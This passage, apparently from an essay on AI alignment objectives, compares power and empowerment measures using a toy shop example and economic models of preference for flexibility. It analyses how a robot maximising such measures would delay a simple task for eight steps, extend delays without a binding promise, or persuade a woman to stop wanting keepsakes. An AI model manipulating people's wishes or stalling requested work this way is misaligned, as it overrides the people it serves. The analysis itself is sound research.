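| The robot shuts it for eight steps | 0.68 bits | −2.74 |
| The robot shuts it for good | 0 bits | −3.32 |
| The shop is open, but she stops wanting keepsakes | 2.08 bits | −1.24 |

Long-term power rewards delay but not refusal, and the fixed delay that scores highest is eight steps. If her own discount factor is 0.99, so that waiting harms her capabilities less, the best delay is 28 steps. This fits Heitzig and Potham's claim that their robot would hesitate before an irreversible act and eventually obey, though eight steps is a long delay when the task is holding a shop door. The promise matters here too, because after one step, restarting the eight-step delay would score slightly higher than waiting the remaining seven. Without a binding promise, the robot would have a reason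 to extend the delay every time.

The last row scores highest, as persuasion did in the hut, because capability also measures what she could do if she tried. In the 2025 version, the robot's model draws people's goals at random, so the robot cannot plan to change them. It could do so with a model that had learned how advice affects people's wishes. Persuasion that left her with a rigid habit of saving would be less attractive to the robot, because the habit would lower her chance of getting a keepsake whenever she wanted one.

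The rules for combining people and moments limit accumulation in other ways. Heitzig and Potham expect, but do not formally prove, that a robot dividing resources between two people would usually split them equally. Suppose each coin gives its owner one bit of power and ξ is 1. Two neighbours with five coins each have an aggregate power of 4 bits, while neighbours with eight and two have 1.98. The robot therefore has little reason to give one neighbour most of the coins. If one neighbour spends until she has two coins while the other saves eight, the robot has a reason to move three coins from the saver to the spender.

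The same rule protects a person's last option the most. With ξ at 1, no increase for another person who starts at 1 bit can make up for reducing one person from 1 bit to 0. With ξ at 2, even raising three others from 1 bit would not be enough. This prevents a robot from sacrificing poor people to enrich others, but a purchase with someone's last coin counts as the same fall to 0. The rule also applies over time. A step at 0 bits adds 1 to the sum inside L, a step at 1 bit adds a half and a step at 10 bits adds about 0.001. A robot therefore gains little from a huge store today if it leads to an empty one later, and it does best to keep supplies steady.

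Heitzig and Potham also make the robot choose softly, which means it favours better actions without always taking the best one. In their gridworld, an advantage of one bit makes an action 32 times as likely. An advantage of 0.04 bits, about what one unburnt stick in a hundred is worth by the count used in the hut, makes it only 1.15 times as likely. Soft choice therefore weakens the reason to interfere with people who have plenty much more than it weakens the reason to interfere with people who have little.

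All these features change the robot's response but not the fall from 2.08 bits to 0, which can still do harm when the measure is used more strictly. Heitzig and Potham suggest letting a robot serve a particular person as long as each action keeps expected long-term power at or above the value of today's power held constant forever. In the shop, that threshold is −1.24 and owning the fish scores −3.32, so the robot could not buy the fish for the woman if she were the only person affected. If she were about to buy it herself, the rule would allow the robot only one action in the table, which is to change her mind. Heitzig and Potham warn that banning any decrease in long-term power may leave the robot with no permitted action.

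### Counting the route instead of the destination

A measure that depends only on where a person ends up doesn't count a meal that leaves no trace. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues (November 2026) avoid this by defining three measures over the whole route. In their version of empowerment, the person can also respond to what happens along the way. Individual power is Heitzig and Potham's formula, with goals defined as sets of routes. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the goal the person is pursuing and the route, or how much someone who didn't know the goal would learn about it by watching the route.

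Goals about routes can include "eat an apple after finishing the coffee", which no description of the final scene would capture. Each goal has a certificate time, the first step at which the route so far guarantees success. For the goal of eating soup, this is the step at which she eats the soup, and nothing later can undo that. For the goal of never spending the coin, it is when the window closes.

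The paper proves that goal revelation can never exceed empowerment. It also proves that individual power sets a lower bound on goal revelation, provided that no route satisfies two goals and all goals are equally likely beforehand. If a person could reliably attain any of her goals, her route must reveal which one she chose. The converse does not hold, as the useless switches and the swapped device showed.

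The four goals in the paper's example with the useless switches have the same structure as the keepsake shop. From a central room, a person can wait or enter any of four rooms that she can never leave. Over three steps she has 13 possible routes, because she can enter any of the four rooms at any step or wait throughout. This table compares four keepsakes with four meals that each last one step. In the rows on goal revelation, the shopper is equally likely to want each of the four items and immediately buys the one she wants.

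| Before buying, with a three-step window | Keepsakes | Trace-free meals |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment over the end state | 2.32 bits | 2.58 bits |
| Empowerment over the whole route | 3.70 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Goal revelation from the end state | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Goal revelation from the whole route | 2 bits | 2 bits |

The meals have 2.58 bits in the first row because the end state still includes a meal if she orders it at the last moment. If she eats at once, the end state is only an empty purse. The whole route includes the meal whenever she eats it, so a meal that leaves no trace counts as an option as much as an ornament she keeps forever.

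However, it counts only in advance. Once she has ordered the soup, she has only one route left, so empowerment and goal revelation are both zero. Individual power gives an even worse result than in the August paper. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues exclude any goal that a person has already attained when the window opens, because an observer would learn nothing about her choices from it. For the woman who owns the fish, this removes the only goal still contributing to the sum, so her individual power is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity, whereas Heitzig and Potham give her 0 bits.

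### Scoring her prospects once

Whether a robot still counts the meal's value depends on whether it scores the woman's prospects once or adds up a new score at every step, as in the table for the hut.

In the shop door example, the robot's choice depends on when it measures the woman's power. If it measures her power only at the start, opening the shop gives her 2.08 bits and an eight-step delay gives her 0.68, so it opens the door at once. Her purchase doesn't lower this score, because the score already includes buying as one of the things she could do. If the robot adds up her power at every step, the delay scores higher, because each step with an unspent coin adds to the total, while steps with a fish add nothing.

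A helper that scored prospects once would have to keep using that score after she acted. Suppose it sees her buy the fish and knows that she would have done so only if she wanted it. The helper can no longer affect the cases in which she wanted a different keepsake. It can still affect whether a woman who wanted the fish has it, so it would protect the fish. A helper that starts a new calculation after the purchase, however, sees someone with only one possible future.

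Keeping to one score also has a drawback, because people change their minds. If the woman tires of the fish in March, an objective fixed in January may not include what she now wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues assume that a person has one goal in each window and a new one in the next. A helper could restart its score whenever a window ended, but if it also cared about its score in the next window, it would again have a reason to prefer that she start that window with her coin unspent. Longer windows postpone this problem but make it harder to list the goals in advance.

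### A menu is worth what someone will choose from it

Economists faced the question of how to value options decades before these measures. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose between sets of options, knowing that they will later pick one thing from the set. He assumed that a set is at least as good as any smaller set inside it, and allowed two sets together to be better than either alone. He proved that people with suitable preferences of this kind act as if they are unsure about their own future tastes. If each taste k has probability p_k and gives an object x the value u_k(x), a standard form of the result is

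V(A) = Σ p_k × (the highest u_k(x) among the objects x in set A)

Suppose the shopper has four equally likely tastes, and with each one she values a different keepsake at 1 and everything else at 0. The full shop is worth 1 to her because it has what she wants whichever taste she has. A shop that sells only the fish is worth ¼. If she must choose before she knows her taste, buying the fish reduces the value available to her by ¾. Once she knows that she wants the fish, the full shop and the fish alone are both worth 1, so buying it does not reduce that value.

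Before the purchase, POWER has the same form as Kreps's model, with random reward functions in place of tastes. The two differ once she buys the fish. In Kreps's model, the set is valuable because she will choose from it, and the object she picks has its own value. POWER treats the fish as another set, with only one option, and values it as though she did not yet know her taste.

Kreps's model has only two stages, which is too few for someone who decides every evening whether to spend. *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* extends the idea to consumption and saving, for a person who is uncertain how much she will want to consume immediately. The value of a choice then includes both today's enjoyment and the later choices it leaves open.

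A woman has one coin, which buys one dinner. Each evening she is equally likely to be keen to eat out or indifferent. Dinner is worth 1 to her when she is keen and 0.2 when she is indifferent, and her discount factor is 0.9. If she waits for a keen evening, the coin's value v satisfies v = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.9v, so it is worth 0.91 before she knows her mood. Keeping it until tomorrow is worth 0.82 after discounting. By the same formula, she should save the coin on an indifferent evening, since 0.82 is more than 0.2, and spend it on a keen one, since 1 is more than 0.82.

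Heitzig and Potham mention a change that would bring their measure closer to this. A robot could start with no idea of a person's goals, learn about them from her actions, and weight each goal by its current probability. With γ at 0.9 and ζ at 2, the woman with a coin has a weighted score of 0.85 if all five goals are equally likely. If she then buys the fish and the robot concludes that she wanted it, her score rises to 1. If the robot bought the fish for her, the purchase would raise her score only if the robot was at least 82% sure that she wanted it, with the remaining probability split evenly among the other four goals. The robot's certainty would also have to fade over time, in case her wishes changed.

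Weighting goals by how likely and how important they are requires learning what people want, which empowerment measures avoid, but people's choices may provide the weights. Ahn and Sarver consider a diner who is unsure whether she will want salad or steak, and so prefers a menu with both. They combine her choice of menu with what she later orders from it. If she anticipates her own tastes correctly, the two choices together show how likely each taste is and how strongly she feels about it. They also describe people who overlook some of their future tastes. A helper that relied only on such a person's choice of menu would undervalue the options she did not know she would want.
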